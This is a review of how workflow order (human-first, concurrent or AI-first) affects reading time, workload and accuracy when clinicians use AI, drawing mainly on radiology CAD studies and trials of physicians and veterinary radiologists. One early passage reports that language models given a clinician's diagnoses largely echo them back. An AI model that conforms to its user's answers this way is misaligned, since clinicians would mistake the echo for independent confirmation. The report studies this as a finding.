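# Time, workload and compliance costs of making people decide before they see AI output

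## Three orders of work and how their costs are measured

In a human-first workflow, a person records a judgment before seeing the AI output and may then revise it. This is meant to keep the person's judgment independent of the AI's. It takes extra time and usually some extra effort, and how much depends on the workflow it is compared with. With concurrent display, the person works through the whole case with the AI output visible from the start. In an AI-first workflow, the AI produces the answer, draft or selection, and the person checks it or sees only some of the cases. Most of the measurements come from medical imaging and from controlled experiments in which professionals or volunteers make decisions with AI advice.

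### One chest scan, three ways

For example, a radiologist might be searching a chest CT scan for lung nodules, small rounded spots that are sometimes early cancers. The hospital's computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on the image. It has marked a real nodule in the right lung and a blood vessel in the left lung that looks like one.

In the human-first order, the marks stay hidden at the start. The radiologist scrolls through the scan, finds the nodule on the right, enters it, and clicks a button that reveals the marks. The mark on the right matches the entry, but there is also a mark on the left, so the radiologist rechecks the left lung, recognises the vessel and closes the case with the first answer unchanged.

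With concurrent display, both marks appear as soon as the scan opens. The radiologist still reads the whole scan but probably looks at the marked places early, and no one can know what the reading would have been without the marks.

In the AI-first order, the radiologist starts with a draft report that lists two nodules. The radiologist checks both locations, deletes the one that is actually a blood vessel, and signs the report. Some AI-first services send the radiologist only the scans on which the software has marked something.

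Chest radiologists already have names for these arrangements. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls the software a second reader if it switches on after the radiologist has read the scan, a concurrent reader if its results are available throughout, and a first reader if the radiologist only checks its results. According to the guide, first-reader systems were not licensed for clinical use in early 2023. Researchers have since begun to time something close to the first-reader arrangement. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), two radiologists reported on ten chest X-rays in nearly the sequence above. They dictated a report unaided, then saw the same case with an AI list of abnormalities and could revise their report, then received a full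 AI report to copy, check and edit.

Work is human-first only if the person records an answer before seeing the AI output; looking at the case first is not enough. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used hospital data on scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of AI alerts arrived after the case was open. The study treats the AI as a concurrent check, which seems right, because starting a few minutes before the alert doesn't commit the radiologist to an answer.

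### Why anyone asks for a first answer

The reasons for having people decide before they see AI output are anchoring and overreliance. Anchoring is the tendency of a final judgment to stay close to the first answer a person sees or gives. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) explains that people adjust away from the anchor with effort, and stop too soon when they are in a hurry. An AI recommendation can act as such an anchor. Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) measured it in an online experiment in which 199 participants had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals, most of them with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's suggestion straight away followed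 it in 64% of the cases where it was wrong. Under three designs that push people to think first, one of them the human-first order, participants still followed it in 48% of such cases. The 48% pools all three designs, so it does not isolate the effect of answering first. Answering first does not remove anchoring either, because the person's own judgment becomes the anchor. This helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when the AI is right and the person is wrong.

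With chatbots, the AI's answer also has to be independent of the clinician's. CAD software never receives the radiologist's answer, but a language model does if that answer is included in the prompt. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians work through written cases with a customised GPT-4. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 3% of the time when the AI answered first, and 48% of the time when it had received the clinician's answers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), Lopez, Everett and colleagues ran a larger test on 61 published case records with 21 configurations of eight models. The share of runs with at least three shared diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the model was given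 an expert's reasoning. An AI that echoes the clinician's first answer speeds up the workflow by reducing disagreements, but its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### What papers call them

The terms for these orders of work developed in separate fields. Radiology uses the term "readers", as does *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of CAD software. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) instead describe them by number of steps in *Who Goes First?*, an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs.

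| Order of work | Name in the paper | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first | Second reader, sequential design | FDA; Gleeson and colleagues (second reader only) |
| Human-first | Two-step workflow | Fogliato and colleagues |
| Human-first | Update | Buçinca and colleagues |
| Human-first | AI-after | Swaroop and colleagues |
| Human-first | AI as second opinion | Everett and colleagues |
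| Concurrent display | Concurrent reader | FDA; Gleeson and colleagues |
| Concurrent display | One-step workflow | Fogliato and colleagues |
| Concurrent display | AI-before | Swaroop and colleagues |
| Concurrent display | AI as first opinion | Everett and colleagues |
| AI-first | First reader | Gleeson and colleagues |

Some labels are misleading about the order of work. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* uses "second reader" to mean that software replaces one of the two people who would otherwise read every mammogram, so nobody necessarily gives a first answer and then revises it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), the group names "AI-first" and "Human-first" refer to the order of blocks of cases. The AI-first group did five cases with the AI and then five without, and the Human-first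 group did the reverse.

### Where the minutes go

Human-first time has four parts: the unaided look, recording the first answer, reading the AI output, and a second look at the case where the two disagree. If d is the share of cases with a disagreement, the average time per case is

T = t(look) + t(record) + t(read AI) + d × t(second look)

In an invented example, the radiologist looks for 180 seconds, takes 20 to record an answer and 20 to read the marks, and disagrees with the software in one case out of five (d = 0.2). Each disagreement requires a second look of 100 seconds. T is then 180 + 20 + 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 240 seconds, or 3,600 / 240 = 15 cases per hour. If the software marks twice as many vessels and d rises to 0.4, T becomes 260 seconds and the rate falls to just under 14 cases per hour.

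Only part of the 180 seconds is time added by the rule, because a radiologist with concurrent display also has to look at the scan and read the marks. The human-first order adds the time spent recording a judgment, the time spent returning to a closed case, and whatever time the marks would have saved during the first look. Returning to the case may be more burdensome than it seems. Fogliato and colleagues liken it to recovering from an interruption, because the reader has finished the analysis and must now reopen it.

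The value of d also depends on the unit used to count disagreements. Fogliato and colleagues asked for a verdict on 33 possible findings in each X-ray, and the final verdicts in their human-first group differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. That is about three or four disagreements per image, so d would be far higher if counted by image.

### Clocks, counts and questionnaires

Most studies take reading time from a software log that runs from opening the case to the final decision. These logs cannot separate time spent thinking from interruptions such as phone calls. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that anyone who spent more than 15 minutes on an image had taken a break, and dropped those readings, about 3% of the total. Their radiologists had told them that complex cases take 10 to 20 minutes, so the cutoff may have removed some hard cases as well as breaks, although the findings held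 whatever the threshold. The problem is much bigger in routine hospital work. The embolism scans in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* took a median of 9.1 minutes to a final report and a mean of 53.9. A few reports left open for hours can distort the mean enough to hide any effect of the order of work, so the median is the safer figure for typical cases.

A log is most useful when it separates the time before the AI output is revealed from the time after, as in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. The time before the reveal is t(look) plus t(record), and the time after it includes time spent on the AI output and any second look. It is impossible to tell from a single total whether people spent their time on the case or on the advice.

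Timing logs sometimes cover only one group. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports reading times only for the AI group, because the researchers had no technical means of timing the control group. Radiologists spent 43% less time on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal than on the rest. This figure compares easier mammograms with harder ones, so it does not measure the time saved compared with reading without AI.

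Managers care about throughput, the number of cases completed per hour or per shift, which can't be calculated from reading time alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians had a one-hour session. They took a mean of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. At those speeds, they would complete 5.7 and 5.2 cases in an hour, but they actually completed 4 and 3.4 on average. The session included a demonstration, and the count leaves out unfinished cases. Real shifts also include other tasks and unfinished cases. Other studies don't measure time at all. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* estimates a 40% cut in reading time from counts of readings, assuming that settling a disputed case takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

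The standard instrument for measuring effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Respondents rate six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six ratings. To set the weights, respondents compare all fifteen pairs of subscales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A subscale chosen in four comparisons has a weight of 4/15. According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) entry, the three kinds of demand concern what the task imposes on the person, while effort, frustration and performance concern how the person interacts with the task. This distinction is useful here because a human-first rule could raise frustration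 without changing how demanding the scan is.

Researchers who study AI advice often use only parts of the questionnaire. Fogliato and colleagues used two questions, on mental demand and frustration. *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* used five ratings after each case, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Buçinca and colleagues measured mental demand by asking participants how much they agreed with one sentence, "I found this task difficult." Scores from these scales cannot be converted into one another.

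The revision rate is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the AI output, and its denominator needs to be stated. Fogliato and colleagues' human-first group changed 70 of 10,560 answers (0.7%), but most of the 10,560 already agreed with the AI, so people had no reason to change them. Among the answers that initially disagreed with the AI, the rate was 5%. Even then, a low rate can result from either good first answers or neglect of the AI.

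### Three comparisons that do not mix

A claim that some order of work "adds 20%" is only meaningful if it states the baseline. The invented radiologist needs 240 seconds per case in the human-first order. If, on the same day, the same person would take 200 seconds with no AI at any stage (the look plus the recording) and 180 seconds with concurrent display, human-first work takes 20% longer than unaided reading and 33% longer than concurrent display. Concurrent display takes 10% less time than unaided reading. The hourly rates are 15 cases for human-first work, 18 for unaided reading and 20 for concurrent display.

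Only a comparison of human-first with concurrent work measures the burden that asking for a first answer adds when the AI is there anyway. Much of the medical literature instead compares AI-aided reading with unaided reading. The FDA recommends unaided reading as the usual control for CAD trials, whether the product is a second reader or a concurrent one. Its concern is accuracy, but any reading times from such a trial are compared with the same control. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a systematic review of studies on lung nodules, reports that time fell with concurrent reading and rose with second reading, relative to unaided reading. The rise is almost inevitable in the sequential design, because the radiologist completes an unaided reading and then does more.

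People who see AI output while they work can be faster or slower than people working unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians took an average of 329 seconds without the AI and 364 seconds with it. Both radiologists in the paediatric MRI study were also slower with the AI overlays. Figures for AI drafts compare AI-first work with unaided work. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) gives a mean reported time of 26.25 minutes for a CT report written without AI and 13.13 minutes when radiologists could copy and edit a draft. That difference does not measure how much time people spend giving their own answer before they see AI output.

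Subtracting one study's figure from another's does not fix this, because the unaided baselines differ in readers, cases and timing rules. Having the same people read the same cases in every order removes much of that variation, but they can remember cases from earlier rounds. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between separate sessions with the same images. The two radiologists who read the ten chest X-rays had only a short distraction between rounds. They had already read each case twice before they saw the AI draft, so a fast last round is partly due to their earlier reading.

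## Reading times in medical imaging

Five reader studies published between 2007 and 2021 compared reading times for CT scans with CAD as second reader and with CAD as concurrent reader. In all five, reading took one to three minutes longer per case with CAD as second reader. The first four tested software that predates current AI, so their detection rates are out of date. Their timings are also out of date to some extent, because the time a radiologist needs to check the marks depends on how many false ones the software makes.

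### Studies that timed both orders

*Comparison of sensitivity and reading time for the use of computer-aided detection* (Beyer, Zierott and colleagues, 2007) compared two ways of using a Siemens prototype that marks possible lung nodules on chest CT scans. Four radiologists first read 50 scans with the marks showing from the start. A median of 14 weeks later, they read each scan again without marks and saw the marks only after they had finished. *CT colonography* (Taylor, Charman and colleagues, 2008) made the same comparison on CT scans of the colon, searched for polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Ten radiologists read 25 scans in one mode, picked at random, and then in the other mode six weeks later.

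*Evaluation of a method of computer-aided detection (CAD) of pulmonary nodules* (2010), by Foti, Faccioli and colleagues in Verona, had four readers examine chest scans from 100 cancer patients. In *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT* (2013), by Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues in Japan, six radiologists, three of them residents, read 50 chest scans in both modes. *Performance and reading time of lung nodule identification on multidetector CT* (2021), by Hsu and colleagues, is the latest of the five. It tested AI-powered software that removes the blood vessels from the image and marks suspicious places in what is left. Three junior and three senior readers read 150 scans unaided, with concurrent display, and with the software as second reader.

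Sensitivity, the share of real nodules or polyps that readers find, is the usual measure of detection. For Taylor and colleagues, the table gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers separate abnormal from normal. For Matsumoto and colleagues, it gives a related figure of merit. Both of these measures have a maximum of 1.

| Study | Readers and scans | Unaided | Concurrent | Second reader | Detection (unaided, concurrent, second reader) |
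|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 4 readers, 50 chest | 294 s | 274 s | 337 s | Sensitivity for nodules above 4 mm: 68%, 68%, 75% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 10 readers, 25 colon | – | 2.9 min less than second reader | – | ROC area: 0.83, 0.88, 0.86 |
| Foti and colleagues | 4 readers, 100 chest | 135 s | 195 s (other readers) | 330 s | Sensitivity: 74%, 80%, 86% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 6 readers, 50 chest | – | 132 s | 210 s | Figure of merit: –, 0.70, 0.72 |
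| Hsu and colleagues | 6 readers, 150 chest | 156 s | 124 s | 197 s | Sensitivity: 64%, 80%, 82% |

The times from Hsu and colleagues are the most useful, because the same six people read the same scans unaided, with marks shown after a first reading, and with marks shown from the start. Compared with reading unaided, they took 41 seconds longer when they had to finish the scan before checking the marks, and 32 seconds less when the marks were there from the start. Asking for a first answer therefore added 73 seconds per scan, or 59%, compared with showing the marks from the start. Nearly half of that difference was search time that the marks would have saved. At these speeds, a reader would finish 18 scans in an uninterrupted hour instead of 29.

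The radiologists in the study by Beyer and colleagues needed a similar time to check the marks, 43 seconds, but having the marks early saved them only 20 seconds. The gap between second-reader and concurrent reading was 63 seconds, or 23%. The unaided time was measured in the first half of the second-reader session, when the radiologists had already seen every scan once, fourteen weeks earlier. That is long enough to forget most scans, but any remaining memory would have shortened the later session, so the true gap may be slightly larger. Matsumoto and colleagues did not time unaided reading, so their gap of 78 seconds could come from slow checking, a shorter search with concurrent display, or both.

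*THE CADIMPACT STUDY* (Neri, 2009) timed the unaided reading of colon scans separately from the checking of the software's prompts. The unaided reading took a mean of 5 minutes 48 seconds, and checking the prompts afterwards added a mean of 1 minute 50 seconds, about a third more. The checking time had a standard deviation of 1 minute 32 seconds, so some scans needed hardly any checking and others needed several minutes, and a service that scheduled by the mean would often misjudge individual scans.

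The Verona study's comparison of second and concurrent reading is unsound, although its figures look like the strongest evidence that second reading is slow. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*, a 2010 news report on the study, two board-certified radiologists read the scans unaided and then, at least two months later, with CAD as second reader. Two residents did all the concurrent readings. Because the two groups differed in both experience and when they saw the CAD output, the 135-second difference between the modes can't be attributed to either factor alone. Residents may well be slower readers. In Hsu and colleagues' study, junior readers took 183 seconds per scan unaided and senior readers took 128. If residents were also slower in Verona, a fair comparison would have shown an even larger gap.

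The same problem affects the detection rates. The residents found 81% and 79.1% of the nodules with concurrent CAD, and the radiologists found 86.8% and 84.5% with CAD as second reader. Since the residents never read the scans unaided, nobody knows how much the marks helped them. Only the two radiologists' readings with and without CAD can be fairly compared. Their reading time rose from 135 seconds unaided to 330 with CAD as second reader, and their sensitivity rose by 12 percentage points. The increase of 195 seconds is more than four times the increase for Beyer's or Hsu's readers. The Verona software made about four false marks per scan, which probably accounts for some of the extra time.

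The evidence that reading before seeing CAD output improves detection is less consistent than the evidence that it takes longer. Beyer's readers found more nodules with CAD as second reader than with concurrent display, a statistically significant difference. Neither Matsumoto's group nor Hsu's found a significant difference in detection between the two modes. In the colon study, the odds of detecting a polyp with concurrent CAD were 0.87 times the odds with CAD as second reader for polyps of 6 mm or more, and 0.76 times when smaller polyps were included (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.01, which just includes no difference). However, the area under the ROC curve was slightly higher with concurrent CAD.

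### Pooling the lung studies

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, October 2026) is a meta-analysis of seven lung-nodule studies, from 2010 to 2022, that compared AI-assisted reading with unaided reading. Few of the studies had usable times. Second-reader use added an estimated 77.5 seconds per case (three studies, 95% confidence interval −57.5 to 212.6), and concurrent use changed the time by an estimated −11.4 seconds (two studies, −498.7 to 476.0). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is statistically significant.

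The lower end of the concurrent interval is physically impossible. It would mean saving more than eight minutes on scans that took readers about two and a half minutes unaided. Such a limit comes from the method, and the arithmetic is worth following because it decides what "not significant" means here. A 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± multiplier × standard error

With a large number of studies, the multiplier is 1.96. With very few, the spread between studies is hard to estimate, and Singh and colleagues allowed for this by using the t-distribution, in which the multiplier depends on the number of studies minus one. It is 4.30 for three studies and 12.71 for two. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 31 seconds for second-reader use and 38 seconds for concurrent use. If the multiplier were 1.96, the second-reader interval would run from about 16 to 139 seconds and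 would exclude zero. The concurrent interval would run from about −87 to 64 seconds and would still include zero.

The cautious multiplier is the right choice for three studies whose results differ this much, with 41 extra seconds in one and 195 in another. But the result reflects thin evidence and doesn't show that second reading adds no time. The meta-analysis also doesn't compare the two modes directly. The head-to-head studies do, and each found a difference in time too large to be chance, though the readers may have caused the difference in Verona.

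Singh and colleagues call the time results exploratory, for several reasons. Their registered protocol listed only sensitivity and false positives as outcomes; they added reading time later. The Verona study reported only the range of its reading times, so they estimated the standard deviation as a quarter of that range. They left out a fourth second-reader study because its unaided readings took 582 seconds, on scans that averaged 9.5 nodules. That decision is sensible, but including the study might have changed the result. They also had no paired data for individual readers and cases, and they warn that their intervals are probably still too narrow.

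The concurrent estimate has a further weakness that Singh and colleagues do not mention in their meta-analysis. It rests on two studies. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, concurrent display saved 32 seconds. In the Verona study, concurrent readings took 60 seconds longer than unaided ones, but residents did the concurrent readings and radiologists did the unaided ones. Singh and colleagues describe all their studies as having the same readers with and without AI, which isn't true of this comparison. Without it, only the study by Hsu and colleagues remains, and it found a clear saving.

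*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, an earlier review of lung-nodule studies from 2017 to 2022, did not pool its results because the studies differed too much. Compared with unaided reading, concurrent reading shortened reporting times by 11.3% to 30%, and second reading lengthened them by 11% to 26%. These ranges are a better rough guide to what to expect than the pooled averages, although only six papers reported times. The reviewers thought concurrent reading was much more feasible in practice because radiologists' schedules are full.

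### Mammograms and breast tomosynthesis

People discussing CAD for breast imaging often cite a 19% increase in reading time and a 29.2% decrease. Both figures compare reading with CAD to reading without it, and neither comes from a study that timed both orders, deciding before seeing the CAD output and deciding after.

The 19% comes from *Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography* (2010), by Tchou and colleagues. Five radiologists read 267 screening mammograms during their clinical work. They took a mean of 118 seconds to reach a decision without CAD, then another 23 seconds to review the CAD images. The 23 seconds don't account for any search time the radiologists might have saved by seeing the marks earlier. Each mass the software marked added 7.3 seconds to the review, and each cluster of calcifications (small calcium deposits) added 3.2 seconds.

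CAD led to additional findings, not necessarily cancers, in five of the 267 cases. The radiologists spent 23 seconds per case reviewing marks, or about 102 minutes in total. That is about 20 minutes per additional finding. The marks also raised the radiologists' confidence in 38 cases and lowered it in 21.

The 29.2% reduction in reading time comes from a study of breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin slices through the breast instead of a single flat picture. Reading tomosynthesis together with ordinary mammograms takes almost twice as long as reading the mammograms alone, so radiologists have more time to save. In *Concurrent Computer-Aided Detection Improves Reading Time of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2018), Richard Benedikt's team had 20 radiologists read 240 cases with and without concurrent CAD, which copied suspicious areas from the slices onto a single summary image.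 Accuracy did not fall when they used CAD. However, the proportion of cancers was up to 20 times that in a screening service, and radiologists may read differently when they know cancer is common.

Other tomosynthesis studies found smaller reductions in reading time. Eun Young Chae's team in Seoul measured 14% for both beginners and experienced readers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Adding CAD to DBT can cut reading time by 14%*. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021) measured 11%, from 41 seconds to 36, with 18 radiologists and 240 examinations. Sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 79.2%.

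That study also helps explain why the savings vary so much. Half of the radiologists had a summary image on which they could click a mark to jump to the right slice. Their mean time fell from 39 seconds to 32. The other half saw the marks only within the stack of slices, and their time fell from 42 seconds to 40. Both groups used the same software, so most of the saving seems to have come from the navigation, although nine readers per group is too few to be sure. Individuals differed even more. Twelve of the 18 were faster with the AI and six were slower, one of them by 38%.

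### Marks made by people

Concurrent marks can save time even when a person makes them instead of software. In the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, four radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners, looked for nodules before the radiologist did (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017, *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*). They had trained on sets of scans and passed a test. The radiologist opened the scan with the radiographer's marks in place, accepted, amended or rejected each one, and then searched for anything the radiographer had missed.

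Four radiologists read 369 people's scans, some unaided and some with the radiographers' marks. With the marks, their mean reading time fell by 21%, from 9.1 minutes to 7.2, about the same proportion as Hsu and colleagues found with AI. (The times are much longer here because they include entering the results in the trial's database.) Mean sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, and false detections rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan.

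Individual radiologists used the marks in different ways, which the averages don't show. One radiologist's reading time fell from 12.4 minutes to 8.6. Another's barely changed, from 7.0 minutes to 6.9, but the share of nodules that radiologist found rose from 62.2% to 84.5%. A reader who is already quick may gain accuracy from the marks without saving time.

The radiologists were doing real screening work, which makes the result more believable in some ways and less precise in others. They switched methods after two months, so they read different patients' scans with and without the marks. They recorded their own times to the nearest minute and sometimes forgot, and one radiologist's records lack 29% of the unaided times. The saving counts only the radiologists' time. A radiographer had to read every scan first, so total staff time may well have gone up.

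Nair and colleagues point out that saving four minutes per scan would matter in a national programme with about 187,500 scans a year. Only one of their radiologists saved nearly that much. At the average saving of 1.9 minutes, the programme would save about 5,900 radiologist hours a year if each scan were read once.

### Searching less

Radiologists who must decide before seeing the AI output have to search the whole scan without knowing where anything is. If they see the software's marks first, they can assess the marked areas and look over the rest more quickly. This is probably where most of the saved time comes from, but they risk overlooking anything the software missed because they pay less attention to the unmarked areas. Small lesions are the most likely to be missed this way.

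Nair and colleagues suggest that this explains an odd result in Beyer's study, where radiologists found no more nodules with concurrent marks than they did unaided. The marks may have helped them find some nodules while the shorter search made them miss others. The colon study fits this explanation, since concurrent reading compared worse with second reading when the smallest polyps were included. But neither study tracked where the radiologists looked, so the explanation is still an inference from totals.

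Jessie Gommers and colleagues recorded radiologists' eye movements as they read mammograms with and without AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent more time on the regions that contained lesions. They did not reach the lesion any sooner, taking 3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 without. The AI's overall category for the examination was visible throughout, but the radiologists had to click a button to see its marks. Gommers thinks they may have been no faster because they began with their usual search and clicked later.

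Cancers that the software misses are more worrying. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study in which the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer, and the readers' gaze was less thorough. Mammograms with no prompts took 25 seconds to read, and those with four or more took 34. Van Winkel and colleagues found the largest time saving, 30%, on the tomosynthesis examinations that the AI had scored as least suspicious. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from cases in which the software finds little, and readers depend on it being right in those cases.

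Concurrent marks don't always shorten reading time. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. With boxes, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they took 4.9 seconds longer over the whole reading and covered more of the lungs. Without boxes, their median times were between 4 and 10 seconds per X-ray. Such quick readings leave little search time to save, and checking a box still takes a few seconds.

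It is a small pilot study, and its design may exaggerate the delay. The radiologists always had the boxes in the first session and read the same X-rays without them in the second, when both the task and the images were more familiar. The timing analysis also covers only X-rays on which the box was correct, so it does not measure how long radiologists take to dismiss a false mark.

The way AI output is displayed can add work. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025) had two radiologists search 100 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. With AI, the radiologists had the original scan and a copy with suspected aneurysms outlined in red, and could open either one first. Both were slower with AI. The junior radiologist's sensitivity rose from 78% to 83%, a difference that could be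 due to chance, and the senior's stayed at 87%. Looking through two sets of images instead of one could easily have cancelled out any search time the outlines saved.

### Current AI

Recent studies of AI in radiology have mostly dropped the second-reader arm, in which radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI output, and compare AI-assisted reading only with unaided reading. The 2021 study by Hsu and colleagues is still the best source on how much reading time a first answer adds on CT. The main newer imaging study to time readers both when they see the AI output from the start and when they answer first is the veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues.

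Reading scans with AI can be much faster than reading them unaided. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of AI for lung cancer screening, cites one study in which the median reading time fell from 160 seconds to 86 and another in which the mean fell from 132 to 98. It also reports that radiographers took a median of 3 or 5 minutes with AI, compared with 10 minutes for unaided radiologists. That comparison is of little use for estimating the time AI saves, because the radiographers worked in a laboratory and the radiologists in a clinic.

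In a 2026 study by Schroeder and colleagues, *AI support enhances lung nodule detection*, 16 radiologists read chest CTs faster when an index of suspected nodules was available at the start. The index consisted of small preview pictures of each one, which the researchers credit for the gain in speed. This fits the finding from tomosynthesis that quick navigation matters as much as the marks.

How much time AI saves also depends on what the radiologist has to report. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of six radiologists reading liver CTs, the median time fell from 38 seconds to 30 with AI when they had to report every lesion, but only from 18 seconds to 17 when they had to report just the lesions that might be metastases from bowel cancer. Software can take over the slow work of marking every harmless cyst, so it saves little time if a service doesn't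 require that work.

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study from Munich in which five radiologists read the X-rays of 1,200 patients unaided and with each of four commercial AI products. Three of the five were significantly faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case. None of the products consistently improved accuracy, and some readers did worse with certain products because of extra false positives.

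Better software could increase or reduce the time added by requiring a first answer. Fewer false marks would shorten the check at the end of a second-reader session. But radiologists who trust the marks more will probably search less when they see them from the start, which would make concurrent reading faster too. If the second effect is stronger, the gap between the two orders will widen even though second reading gets faster. Only a study that times both orders with the same current software could settle this.

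It would also have to take place in a working department. Hwang and colleagues tested AI during routine reading of low-dose chest CTs from 911 patients. Readings with AI took an average of 15 seconds longer than those without, but the difference was not significant, according to Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening*. The AI group also produced twice as many recommendations for follow-up imaging. Hwang and colleagues think any gain in speed will depend on fitting the tool better into hospitals' existing systems, according to AuntMinnie.

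## Experiments that change only the order

In the CT studies, deciding before seeing the software's marks added one to three minutes to each scan. Two later experiments, one with physicians diagnosing written cases and one with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, found smaller differences, from nothing measurable to about 15%. In both, two groups worked on the same cases with the same AI, but each group saw its output at a different point. In most of the CT studies, the same readers worked in both orders. People vary a lot in how fast they work, so small differences in time are harder to detect between separate groups.

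### Physicians with written cases

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 physicians, 39 of them residents, each attended a one-hour session and worked through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people, which put 27 physicians in the concurrent group and 43 in the human-first group.

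The concurrent group pasted each case into a customised GPT-4 at the start and could use its five diagnoses and seven next steps while they wrote. The human-first group wrote complete answers using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers.

The concurrent group averaged 631 seconds per case. The human-first group averaged 57 seconds (9%) longer, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

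Six physicians, all in the human-first group, failed to follow the instructions on at least one case. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers or continued an old conversation instead of starting a new one. The main analysis includes these physicians. When Everett and colleagues excluded all of their cases, the human-first group's mean time per case rose from 688 seconds to 723, or from 5.2 cases an hour to 5.0. The gap between the groups grew to 92 seconds (15%) and became statistically significant (p = 0.016).

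The six must have been fast. If they finished the average number of cases, the published means imply that they took about 470 seconds per case. Even if each finished all six cases, the figure would be about 580, still quicker than the concurrent group. They may have saved time by skipping steps, in which case 92 seconds is a fair estimate of how much time the rule adds for people who follow it. Or they may just have been quick workers, in which case removing them from one group and no one from the other exaggerates the gap. For planning a service, 57 seconds is probably the better figure, since some staff will skip steps too.

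The p-values, including the 0.016, probably also overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers compared times with a t-test on individual cases, but each physician contributed several cases, and a slow physician is likely to be slow on all of them. A test that accounted for this would probably give larger p-values.

Besides order, the groups differed in how they got the synthesis, a table that set the physician's diagnoses beside the AI's and commented on each. The human-first group got it automatically, except in about 10% of cases, when the AI failed to produce it. The concurrent group had to ask for it. Reading the table takes time, so some of the 57 seconds may be due to the table rather than to answering first.

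Physicians could also converse with the AI after reading its response. In the concurrent group, 24 of 27 did so at least once, compared with 29 of 43 in the human-first group. These conversations may have used up some of the time the concurrent group saved by seeing the AI's answer early.

The human-first group also completed 15% fewer cases in the session, more than the 9% difference in time per case would explain. With so few cases in an hour, someone slightly slower can finish one fewer, so the gap would probably be smaller over a full working day.

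The concurrent group scored 85% and the human-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The baseline was 75%, the human-first group's score with conventional resources before they saw the AI's response. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the concurrent group did better by 8.9% (p = 0.026). The extra minute therefore did not measurably improve accuracy over concurrent display. But the AI working alone scored higher than either group, and early access to a less accurate system might not have helped as much.

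### Veterinary radiologists with X-rays

Nineteen radiologists at Mars, the pet healthcare company, took part in the study by Fogliato and colleagues, 11 with concurrent display and 8 in the human-first order. Each read 40 X-rays in two series of 20. For each of 33 possible findings, they used a slider to rate how likely it was, marked it present or absent, and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. Radiologists in the human-first group then pressed a button to see the AI's confidence in each finding, with red triangles beside those it had flagged.

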